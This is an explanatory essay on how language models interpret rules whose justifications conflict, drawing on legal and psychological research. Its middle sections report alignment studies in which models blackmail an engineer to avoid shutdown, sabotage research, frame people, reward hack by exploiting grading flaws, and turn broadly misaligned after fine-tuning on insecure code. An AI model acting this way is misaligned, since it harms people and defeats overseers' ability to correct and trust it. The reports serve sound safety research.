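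When Grimmelman and colleagues made the question multiple-choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 tended to choose option A, whichever date it contained. The order of the options affected GPT-4 and GPT-4o less, but swapping the spouses' names lowered the share of their responses that avoided a direct answer from about 80 percent to about 50 percent.

These models are all old now, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for newer ones. The ratings Nunes and colleagues collected from 2025 models were much more stable when the instructions changed. But their stories made the facts, the rule and its purpose clear, while the prenuptial agreement fits both readings. Grimmelman and colleagues suggest that when two answers are reasonable, meaning helps less to predict the next word, so features such as formatting have more influence. That could make models especially unstable in separating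 cases.

### Several readings of one principle

Developers' rules for models are often more open to interpretation than a ban on vehicles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models from 2024 and 2025 whether chatbot answers complied with 56 principles from an early version of Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," this happened in more than 85 percent.

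The researchers also asked each model to read the principles narrowly, by their text, and then broadly, by their purpose. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the broad reading more often matched what all five models had decided without guidance. This counts against the idea that language models simply prefer wording to purpose, though a principle such as "minimize existential risks for humanity" has little precise wording to follow.

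He and colleagues tested two remedies borrowed from law. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of interpreters who think an answer complies. H is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly.

The first remedy is modeled on the canons judges use to read statutes. The researchers tested 12 instructions for reading a principle on the five most disputed principles, giving all five models the same instruction each time. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without an instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over "minimize assumptions about the user," but only a few reduced it over "humanity's benefit."

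The second remedy is to rewrite the principle, as a government agency might clarify a vague statute. One model proposed revisions, and another judged conversations under each of the 12 reading instructions. The researchers kept the revisions that reduced disagreement. For five principles, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Disagreement was already modest before the revisions, since entropy would be 0.41 if one of the 12 judgments differed from the rest in every conversation.

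The revisions may have reduced disagreement partly by weakening the requirements. One principle originally required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version requires only that the answer not "promote or condone" it. An answer unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, clearly satisfies the new version but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new wording settled whether a model has a duty to speak out against torture, and it was chosen because it produced more agreement.

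*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes a similar objection. It uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model picks one of several legitimate meanings and bypasses the debate through which people would normally settle the meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find which of its library books depicted "sex acts," because a law prohibited such books. The librarians would not be able to tell from a yes or no about the Bible that it was a borderline case.

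Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that disagreement about "humanity's benefit" reflects real moral differences, so treating it as noise is a mistake. They would be more worried if every model agreed, because users would then have no sign that anyone had made a choice. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models make such a choice. The Court also chose between two readings of "search," but Taft and Brandeis published their reasons, so anyone could see that it had chosen.

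Choosing a model can settle a dispute in the same way. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that picking a language model is now "an exercise of legal judgment" on this question.

### A test built on copyright

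A model could give a literal verdict because it learned in training to favor a rule's wording, because the prompt told it to apply the law, or because it follows the predictability justification. Asking the model would not show which explanation is right because, as Posner points out, the reasons it gives may not be what produced its decision. The copyright cases could help distinguish these explanations.

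Suppose a statute in an invented country reads, "No one may copy a protected book without the author's permission," and allows no fair use defense. The invented country makes it harder for a model to repeat what Alsup or Chhabria wrote. The restaurant stories include the rule's purpose, but here the researchers would leave it out and ask about four cases in which no author has given permission.

| Case | Wording | Incentive | Expression | Consent |
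|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling pirated copies of a novel | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scanning novels to train a model that neither repeats them nor competes with them | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Flooding the market with novels from a model that learned from no protected books | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Having staff read novels and describe the plots in their own words, then training a quiz program on these notes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

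Each column has a different pattern, so consistent answers would show whether a model follows the wording or one of the three justifications. The researchers would repeat every case with different names, phrasing and option order. If the verdicts changed with these details, the model would not be following any column reliably.

If a model's answers match the wording column, the researchers could vary the instructions, asking it to apply the statute as written, to decide what would be best, or simply to decide. If the model follows the wording only when told to apply the statute as written, the prompt explains its verdicts.

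Researchers could change the scanning case to separate a learned preference for wording from the predictability justification. In the new version, everyone agrees that the statute's words forbid such scanning, but authors and companies have all treated it as allowed for 20 years and planned around that custom. Enforcing the words would now surprise everyone, so the predictability justification favors allowing the scan. A model with a learned preference for wording would still forbid it.

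If a model forbade the scan in 90 of 100 versions without the custom and in 85 with it, a preference for wording would better explain its answers. If the count fell to 20 with the custom, predictability would be the better explanation, unless an equally long but irrelevant history caused a similar drop. The result would hold only for the model version the researchers tested, since two of OpenAI's models gave opposite answers about the prenuptial agreement.

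## What changes when a model is taught the reasons

Old court opinions contain reasons as well as verdicts, so a developer could train a model on both. Each of the 10,000 routine negligence verdicts might come with a sentence explaining either that the driver had wronged the victim or that the threat of damages makes drivers pay attention. That sentence would affect the model's answer about the man with the ladder only if models act on the reasons in their training data, instead of just learning to repeat them.

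### The same code with a harmless reason

The clearest evidence that a reason can matter comes from training models on computer code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterward the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Misaligned* behavior goes against what the developers intended, usually in a harmful way.

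*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets from the original experiment. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second dataset had the same insecure answers as the original, the stated reason must have made the difference. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the code was no longer evidence of malice.

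The reason limited how far the lesson spread, but it did not stop the models from learning the habit itself. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models given the teaching purpose in training kept writing insecure code about as often as models trained without it.

Even that limit was weaker than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside text that resembled the training requests, for example by adding that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained with the teaching purpose then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never without the added text. GPT-4o models gave such answers only 0.3 percent of the time even with the added text. For GPT-4.1, the reason had partly confined the misbehavior to prompts that sounded related to teaching.

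### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned this effect into a training technique called *inoculation prompting*. Suppose a developer has correct answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and wants a model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removes it after training. A GPT-4.1 model trained this way answered new questions in English, often in capitals. The instruction probably already made the model likely to write in Spanish, so learning to produce it required little change to the model's parameters. The instruction didn't mention capitals, so the model had to learn to use them through training.

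The same technique works on insecure code. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, emergent misalignment almost disappeared. An instruction about writing code, with no mention of errors, did not help, so the content of the instruction mattered. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the best instructions were the ones that most strongly brought out the unwanted behavior before training.

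Anthropic has tried the technique against the effects of *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. It reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists known drawbacks. The technique fails when no instruction can produce the unwanted behavior, for example because the model refuses. In reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to try more of the strategies the developer wants to avoid. The technique can also suppress wanted traits, and the unwanted behavior may return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

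Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs. But restoring the instruction afterward raised the rate to almost 100 percent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model call itself Hitler again.

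A model that understood the instruction as a reason for the strange answers should not have given them when told the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented cue word. Negating the training instruction often still brought out the misbehavior, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. Shared wording explains only part of this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal activity was a better predictor than text similarity of which prompts would revive a behavior. A model taught negligence law with economic explanations might likewise apply deterrence only when a question resembles those explanations, and not when a widow asks in her own words.

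### Anthropic's experiments with reasons

The reasons in the insecure-code experiment explained why a user wanted something. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied reasons for behaving well, which are closer to justifications for a rule. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action 22 percent of the time on average.

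The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved properly. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses using a temporary instruction, which they deleted before training. It told the model, for instance, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. Claude still behaved properly in every transcript, but it said more about why its behavior was correct. In one, it listed its obligations before declining to alter performance data, noting that this would falsify records. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

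| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with correct behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with reasoning about values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of test-like scenarios with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

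The advice data was the most efficient, although it resembled the tests least. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defenses should be able to cut more of the network's capacity without human approval. The existing limit dates from an accident in which an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude replies that the company should find out why that happened and make sure it has fixed the causes before relaxing the limit. It also suggests treating small, reversible measures separately. Claude reasons from what the limit was meant to prevent to what the company should do about faster attacks.

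To produce this dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, revised the users' messages, and drafted answers with instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. When the researchers left out this last step, the trained model took the misaligned action 19 percent of the time, hardly better than with no additional training. Leaving out the revision of the users' messages raised the rate only to 2 percent.

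The unrevised answers also gave advice on ethical dilemmas, and Claude had drafted them with the constitution in mind, so they presumably contained reasons too. Including some reasoning therefore seems not to be enough. How well the reasons matched the constitution may have mattered more, but rewriting could also have improved the recommendations themselves, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

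Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on it scored better on a broad automated assessment of misaligned behavior than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one comparison. In further experiments, the benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted after later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully applied the documents to themselves. The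 researchers do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking when the training environment rewards it.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from training on documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had given a fairly small language model many additional documents about AIs behaving well. Its misalignment score fell from 45 to 9 percent, although later training weakened the effect. OpenAI's follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), tested documents from the same collection on a model about the size of its o4-mini. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that usually uses ordinary documents instead of conversations.

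One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the good action, a second on 230,000 in which they chose the bad one, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and programming. On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. All three copies were indistinguishable on average across tests in which they acted as agents.

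These documents explain why each AI avoided the other action, but they don't give reasons for a rule. In one, an AI called Astra monitors another program's code in a data center and chooses honesty over deception. The story explains Astra's choice but gives no general rule and no way to work out what Astra should do when honesty conflicts with something else. Anthropic's documents discussed a single constitution from many angles, and its advice data applied that constitution to hard cases. OpenAI also left out safety training, so its results do not show whether such stories would help a model that is later trained to behave well in conversations.

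Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote a list of desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash, then generated training documents describing a Gemini with these traits and training conversations in which it displayed them. The conversations were mostly about difficult advice. The team tested the trained models in quite different situations, including long conversations with a simulated patient who tried to get them to confirm his delusions. Training on the conversations helped on all four safety tests, with mild to significant gains. Training on the documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations.

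The early document-trained models recalled more of the traits when asked about important values, but did not yet show them consistently in conversation. Hahm and colleagues found the same gap between recall and behavior with their invented characters.

Knowing a reason may also fail to help when it conflicts with something the model learned earlier. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably and defended that view in debates. But when the researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack programming tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Stating much the same reason in the prompt during reinforcement learning prevented the misalignment.

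In another experiment by Jose and Stastny, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did lead models trained to reward hack to adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an old one. Corrective justice and deterrence are both familiar from pretraining, so a developer who wants a model to follow the one it currently favors less may face the harder task of replacing an old association.

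### Examples that fit two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to the problem with old verdicts. They invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a seven-clause charter based on fairness or by maximizing profit. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same ship.

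These assignments could not teach the copies which motive to follow, so any difference between them had to come from the documents they had read beforehand. When the charter and profit called for different ships, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the profitable ship 92 percent of the time.

A few separating cases in the fine-tuning data were enough to undo this. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first copy followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The same share of examples that favored the charter reduced the other copy's preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent. In conversation, the copy that now chose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its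 principles would have missed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on clauses that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when all the fine-tuning examples favored the charter, the model followed two such clauses only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described those clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments weakened the documents' effect. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose profit.

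These results suggest that a few contrary verdicts could outweigh a long explanation for a model trained on case law. If a developer explained the privacy justification at length but left cases like *Olmstead* in the fine-tuning data, the model might learn to decide cases by property rights while still praising privacy. The comparison is imperfect because the shipping rules were fictional and the models had no prior leanings about them.

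In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied the reasons given for them. They trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on five rules, including ones about honesty, avoiding harm and favoring America. One version of the training gave no reasons, and another attributed the rules' authority to the model's constitution. A third used American interests to justify the rules that weren't about favoring America. For example, it justified avoiding harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting its models not to cause harm. When asked to explain a choice, the model from the second version cited its constitution and the model from the third cited benefits to America, so both had learned the reasons.

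The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. All three gave harmful answers about equally often, and none did consistently better on wider tests of misalignment. This is limited evidence against the idea that any reason makes a rule more durable, since the researchers trained one small model once per version and deliberately rewarded breaking the rules. They tested whether the models would keep the rules, but did not look for cases where American interests and the bare rules would lead to opposite verdicts.

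### Explained values or explicit rules

Anthropic's constitution favors judgment over fixed rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes it as saying that clear rules are predictable and easier to evaluate, but that they "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad outcomes when followed rigidly. Judgment can adapt to unforeseen situations. A model can hardly exercise judgment about a rule without knowing its purpose, so the argument for judgment also supports explaining the rules that remain.

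Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations worked better than demonstrations alone, which supports the argument. They think combining the two works best. Google DeepMind used demonstrations alone to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each conversation it trained on was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Explaining that clarifying questions are for resolving real doubts might have prevented this, though the team fixed such problems by looking for overused patterns in the data.

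Explicit rules are useful because they are easy to check. If a specification forbids a model to name a private person from a photograph, a tester can tell whether the model obeyed, but two testers may disagree about whether it respected that person's privacy. Specific wording also gives developers finer control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved fairly well, but more detailed principles were better for steering particular behaviors. The five models that He and colleagues tested also disagreed especially often about "humanity's benefit," so the effect of a general principle may depend a lot on which model applies it.

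Long lists of rules cause a different problem. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared how AI judges applied a rule on its own and as part of a full set. When their judgments differed, the judges were almost always more lenient with the full set. This affected several of the highest-ranking rules in OpenAI's specification, including one about trying to prevent imminent harm. Adding a rule for every foreseeable case where a rule's justifications diverge could therefore weaken the existing rules.

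A developer can also write a clear and persuasive explanation and still not know what training on it will do. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how this changed their adherence to other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected adherence to the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

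A specification can combine a checkable rule with an explanation that guides the model in unforeseen cases. But if it gives two reasons for the rule, it also has to specify which matters more when they conflict. Google DeepMind's most successful list of traits included guidance on how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects that this guidance helped but did not test it separately.

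### Teaching the right reason

None of these experiments used a legal rule with two respectable justifications. Blackmail, sabotage and framing an innocent person are wrong whether someone cares mainly about the victim, the law or trust in AI. Anthropic's results show that teaching a model good explanations can help it reach such verdicts in unfamiliar situations. If a rule's justifications supported different verdicts in a case, a developer would first have to choose which verdict the explanation should support.

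Teaching a model the reason for a rule helps only if the reason is the right one. A model that learned to explain negligence verdicts by deterrence would probably excuse the company whose car killed the man with the ladder. If most people think the company owes his widow compensation, this model would be wrong more consistently than one trained on the verdicts alone, which might be undecided. It would also give a sensible explanation for its answers, so users would have less reason to suspect a mistake.

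The choice could also go unnoticed. Claude wrote and revised the explanations in Anthropic's advice data, and Kutasov and colleagues give a copyright dispute over AI-generated content as an example of a suitable scenario. If the constitution doesn't specify whether copyright is mainly meant to protect expression or to encourage people to write, the model revising the answer has to favor one purpose or avoid the question. Training on thousands of such answers could give the next model the same preference. This would be the kind of hidden choice between meanings that Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about, but made during training instead of in a conversation.

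Researchers could test legal reasons much as Baines and colleagues tested shipping rules. They would fine-tune four copies of a model on the same routine negligence verdicts, adding no explanations for the first copy, explanations based on corrective justice for the second, explanations based on deterrence for the third, and an equal number of each kind for the fourth. They would then have all four decide new cases like the ladder case, varying the repair cost and the number of lives.

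If reasons work in law as the documents did in the shipping experiment, the second copy should usually hold the company liable, and the third should usually excuse it when the repair costs more than it saves. To check that the copies had learned more than a vocabulary, the researchers could describe a cheap repair in the widow's words and an expensive one in an economist's, then swap the styles. A copy that followed deterrence should hold the company liable when the repair was cheap and excuse it when the repair was expensive, whichever style described it. The copy that saw both kinds of explanation would show what a model does when its training supplies both justifications without ranking them, which is roughly what pretraining on real legal writing does.

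## How to find out which justification people endorse

A developer who wants to teach a model the right reason for a rule first has to find out which reason people accept. Researchers call any procedure for finding out what people value *elicitation*, whether it involves asking people or observing their judgments. The simplest procedure is a survey, which could ask a thousand people whether careless drivers should pay because it repairs a wrong or because it makes other drivers more careful. Most would have an answer, but psychologists who study punishment have found that people's answers to such questions reveal little about how they decide cases.

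### Stated and applied reasons for punishment

Criminal punishment has two familiar justifications. Under *just deserts*, an offender should suffer in proportion to the wrong he did. Under deterrence, the penalty should be large enough to stop people from committing the offense. Both support punishing an ordinary thief, but his motive matters for desert, while the chance of catching him matters for deterrence. If offenders usually escape, deterrence requires a larger penalty for those the police catch, as in the argument for punitive damages against Tesla.

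Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, tested which of these facts change the sentences people give. They gave each of 336 Princeton students one version of a short story about a crime and asked how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. In some versions the offender was more blameworthy; for instance, he had embezzled to pay for a lavish life rather than to help his company's underpaid factory workers overseas. Separately, the researchers varied either how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, since a widely reported sentence can deter more people.

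| Average recommended severity | Deterrence favors a lighter penalty | Deterrence favors a heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Less blameworthy offender | 4.09 | 4.17 |
| More blameworthy offender | 5.34 | 5.46 |

Greater blame raised the penalty by about 1.3 points, while the facts relevant to deterrence raised it by about 0.1, which could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 329 students and sharper contrasts between the stories, found the same. The students gave the less blameworthy offender three or four weeks in jail and the more blameworthy one a year. They rated the hard-to-detect crimes as much harder to detect than the others, so they had noticed the facts relevant to deterrence but ignored them when choosing sentences.

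In a third experiment, the researchers compared 351 students' stated views on punishment with the sentences they gave. The students said they supported both theories, with desert slightly ahead (5.4 against 4.7 out of 7). They wanted the company in the story to put more resources into preventing such crimes (5.5) than into catching the culprit (4.2). Yet the sentences they gave him depended on his motive, not on how hard the crime was to detect. Even the resources they wanted for prevention increased when his motive was worse, but not when the crime was harder to detect.

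The students may have wanted to deter crime without knowing how. In another group of students, 68 percent recognized the detection rate as a concern of deterrence theory, which is some evidence against this. But someone can know that detection matters without knowing which way to adjust the sentence. In the second experiment, the researchers explained to 96 students that deterrence requires harsher penalties for crimes that are unlikely to be detected, then asked them to sentence the offender again on that theory. The students raised the penalty whichever story they had read. So they fairly clearly sentenced by desert at first, but it is less clear that they did not care about deterrence. If a fact doesn't change someone's verdict, they may reject the justification that makes it relevant, or they may accept the justification but misapply it.

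Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) found a similar gap in nationally representative samples. In one study, 133 people set punishments according to what offenders deserved, but the reasons they gave did not correlate with the punishments they had chosen. In another, 125 people rated laws designed to deter as fair in the abstract, then often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied. One example was a school policy of expelling students for any drug violation. A parent might approve of that policy in general but object when it led to a girl being expelled for carrying a painkiller.

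Direct questions are somewhat useful. In the 2002 experiments, students who said they favored deterrence were slightly more sensitive to the facts relevant to it. The wording of the question also matters. Carlsmith and colleagues describe earlier research in which supporters of the death penalty most often said that it deterred murder. When researchers showed them strong evidence that it did not, their support stayed the same. People asked why they support a rule may give a reason because it sounds plausible. That reason can be tested with the follow-up question that separated Brandeis from Taft, which is whether they would still support the rule without the benefit they just named.

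### Arguments for answers people had not given

People can also produce good reasons for verdicts they never reached. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to fill in a two-page survey on moral questions. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, while others rated statements about issues in the news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism.

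The survey was on a clipboard, with some of the statements printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed. A participant who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now found her mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

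Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversals, even counting people who only mentioned a suspicion afterward. At least one reversed answer was accepted by 69 percent of participants. Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The accepted reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when someone had chosen 1 or 9, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

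People sometimes fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, and give reasons for the one they didn't choose. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have found it in many kinds of choice, and that people often come to like the option they were tricked into defending. An interviewer who asks for reasons may therefore change the opinion she is trying to measure. It would be safer to collect all of a person's verdicts before asking for any explanations.

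The experiment also raises doubts about verdicts, since participants accepted reversed verdicts and invented reasons for them. A single answer to a single story could be just as easy to reverse. Comparing many answers reduces this problem, because carelessness unrelated to the facts of the story adds noise without favoring one justification. Hall and colleagues also found that politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles, which is a small reason to ask about concrete cases that people already care about.

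### Varying one feature at a time

Researchers could use the method of the punishment experiments to study rules that AI has affected. They would list the facts that each justification makes relevant, write short stories (*vignettes*) in which these facts vary independently, and see which facts change people's verdicts. A design that includes every combination of these facts is called *factorial*.

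For copyright, suppose each story describes a company that trains a model on novels without permission. In half the stories, the model repeats long passages from the novels to its users, and in the other half it repeats nothing. In half of each group, the novelists' sales fall by 50 percent because readers turn to the model, and in the rest they do not change. Everything else stays the same. Comparing a book pirate with an AI company would be less useful, because people might object to the pirate's dishonesty or to AI in general.

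| | Authors' sales fall by half | Authors' sales do not change |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats long passages | Expression: forbidden. Incentive: forbidden | Expression: forbidden. Incentive: allowed |
| The model repeats nothing | Expression: allowed. Incentive: forbidden | Expression: allowed. Incentive: allowed |

The justifications lead to different verdicts in only two of the four cells, where the model either repeats passages without hurting sales or hurts sales without repeating anything. Court records and old news stories mostly describe cases in the upper left cell, where the model does both, so a person who forbids the use could hold either view.

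The two cells where the justifications agree are still worth including. Suppose 90 percent of people forbid the use when the model repeats passages and sales fall, 70 percent when it only repeats passages, 30 percent when only sales fall, and 10 percent when neither happens. Repeating passages then adds 60 percentage points whether or not sales fall, and falling sales add 20 points whether or not the model repeats passages. When both happen or neither does, 10 percent of people depart from both justifications, which gives an estimate of how often people answer carelessly or for some other reason. If many more than 10 percent had forbidden the use when neither happens, that would suggest they followed the consent justification, which forbids the use in all four cases.

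Suppose a share s of people endorse the expression justification, the rest endorse the incentive justification, and everyone follows their own justification 90 percent of the time. The share who forbid the use when the model only repeats passages is then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). If that share is 0.7, then s = 0.75, so three-quarters of people would endorse expression and a quarter incentive.

The same percentages could also come from a population in which everybody gives some weight to both justifications. To tell the difference, researchers could ask each person about four separating cases. If each person follows one justification 90 percent of the time, about 66 percent of them will side with the same justification in all four. If instead each person sides with expression 70 percent of the time, independently in each case, only about 25 percent will be that consistent. A developer might offer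 people who mostly follow one justification a choice between two models, but people who give weight to both would want a model that weighs both concerns.

### How much one question can reveal

Most people will answer only a few questions, so it helps to know in advance which ones are worth asking. Let V be a person's verdict and J the justification she follows. The expected information from a question is

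I(V; J) = H(V) − Σⱼ P(j) H(V | j)

H(V) is the entropy of her answer in bits, the same measure that He and colleagues used for disagreement between models. H(V | j) is the entropy that remains once we know she follows justification j, and the sum averages this over the justifications, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting that average from H(V) removes the uncertainty due to noise and leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing her justification.

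Suppose she is equally likely to follow expression or incentive, and her answer matches the one she follows 90 percent of the time. In a separating case, she is equally likely to say "allowed" or "forbidden," so H(V) is 1 bit. Knowing her justification would let us predict her answer with 90 percent confidence, leaving an average entropy of 0.47 bits. The question therefore yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When both justifications forbid the use, she says "forbidden" with 90 percent probability whichever one she follows. H(V) and the average entropy are then both 0.47 bits, so the question yields 0 bits.

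A separating case quickly becomes less informative as people become less consistent, yielding only 0.12 bits if she follows her justification 70 percent of the time. By the same calculation, if the reason people state matches the one they apply 60 percent of the time, asking for it yields about 0.03 bits. That is roughly an eighteenth of what a separating case yields when people follow their justification 90 percent of the time. The 60 percent is only an illustration, since the punishment studies do not supply such a figure, but it shows that a question that sounds more relevant can be much less informative.

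The formula counts only the justifications that researchers have listed. A person who follows some other justification will appear to answer at random, or to follow whichever listed justification happens to match her answers.

### What the public thinks copyright is for

Copyright provides a good example of a missing justification. In *Intuitive intellectual property law*, Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017) asked 506 American adults, recruited to match the national population, to rank four reasons for having laws on creative works and inventions. Of these adults, 39 percent ranked preventing plagiarism first, 24 percent chose creators' natural right to control what they make, 21 percent chose incentives, and 16 percent chose freedom of personal expression. Preventing plagiarism also came first in their earlier survey of 116 people recruited online.

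Neither Alsup nor Chhabria treated preventing plagiarism as a purpose of copyright, and American law generally does not excuse copying because the copier names the author. Fast and colleagues therefore call the public's view the "plagiarism fallacy." That label is right if people are describing existing law, but if they are saying what the law should do, their view is another justification for copyright.

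The researchers also checked whether people apply it. Participants read stories in which someone copied a song, a painting, a medical invention or a piece of engineering without permission. They said whether the copying should be allowed, regardless of the law, and then whether it should be allowed if the copier had credited the creator.

| Subject | Should be allowed | Should be allowed with credit |
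|---|---|---|
| Music | 49% | 67% |
| Painting | 58% | 73% |
| Medical | 48% | 66% |
| Engineering | 50% | 62% |

Credit changed many verdicts in every field, so the reasons people stated and the reasons they applied agree here. But each participant answered both versions in a row, which made it obvious that credit was supposed to matter. Credit might also help a creator find customers, so someone who cared about incentives could approve of it too.

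People were also more willing to allow copying part of a work than all of it. This fits both the expression justification, because the copier takes less, and the incentive justification, because part of a song is a poorer substitute for the song. The stories all keep the old linking fact in place, and none describes a flood of new works that copy nothing, so we can't tell from them whether the public would side with Alsup or Chhabria.

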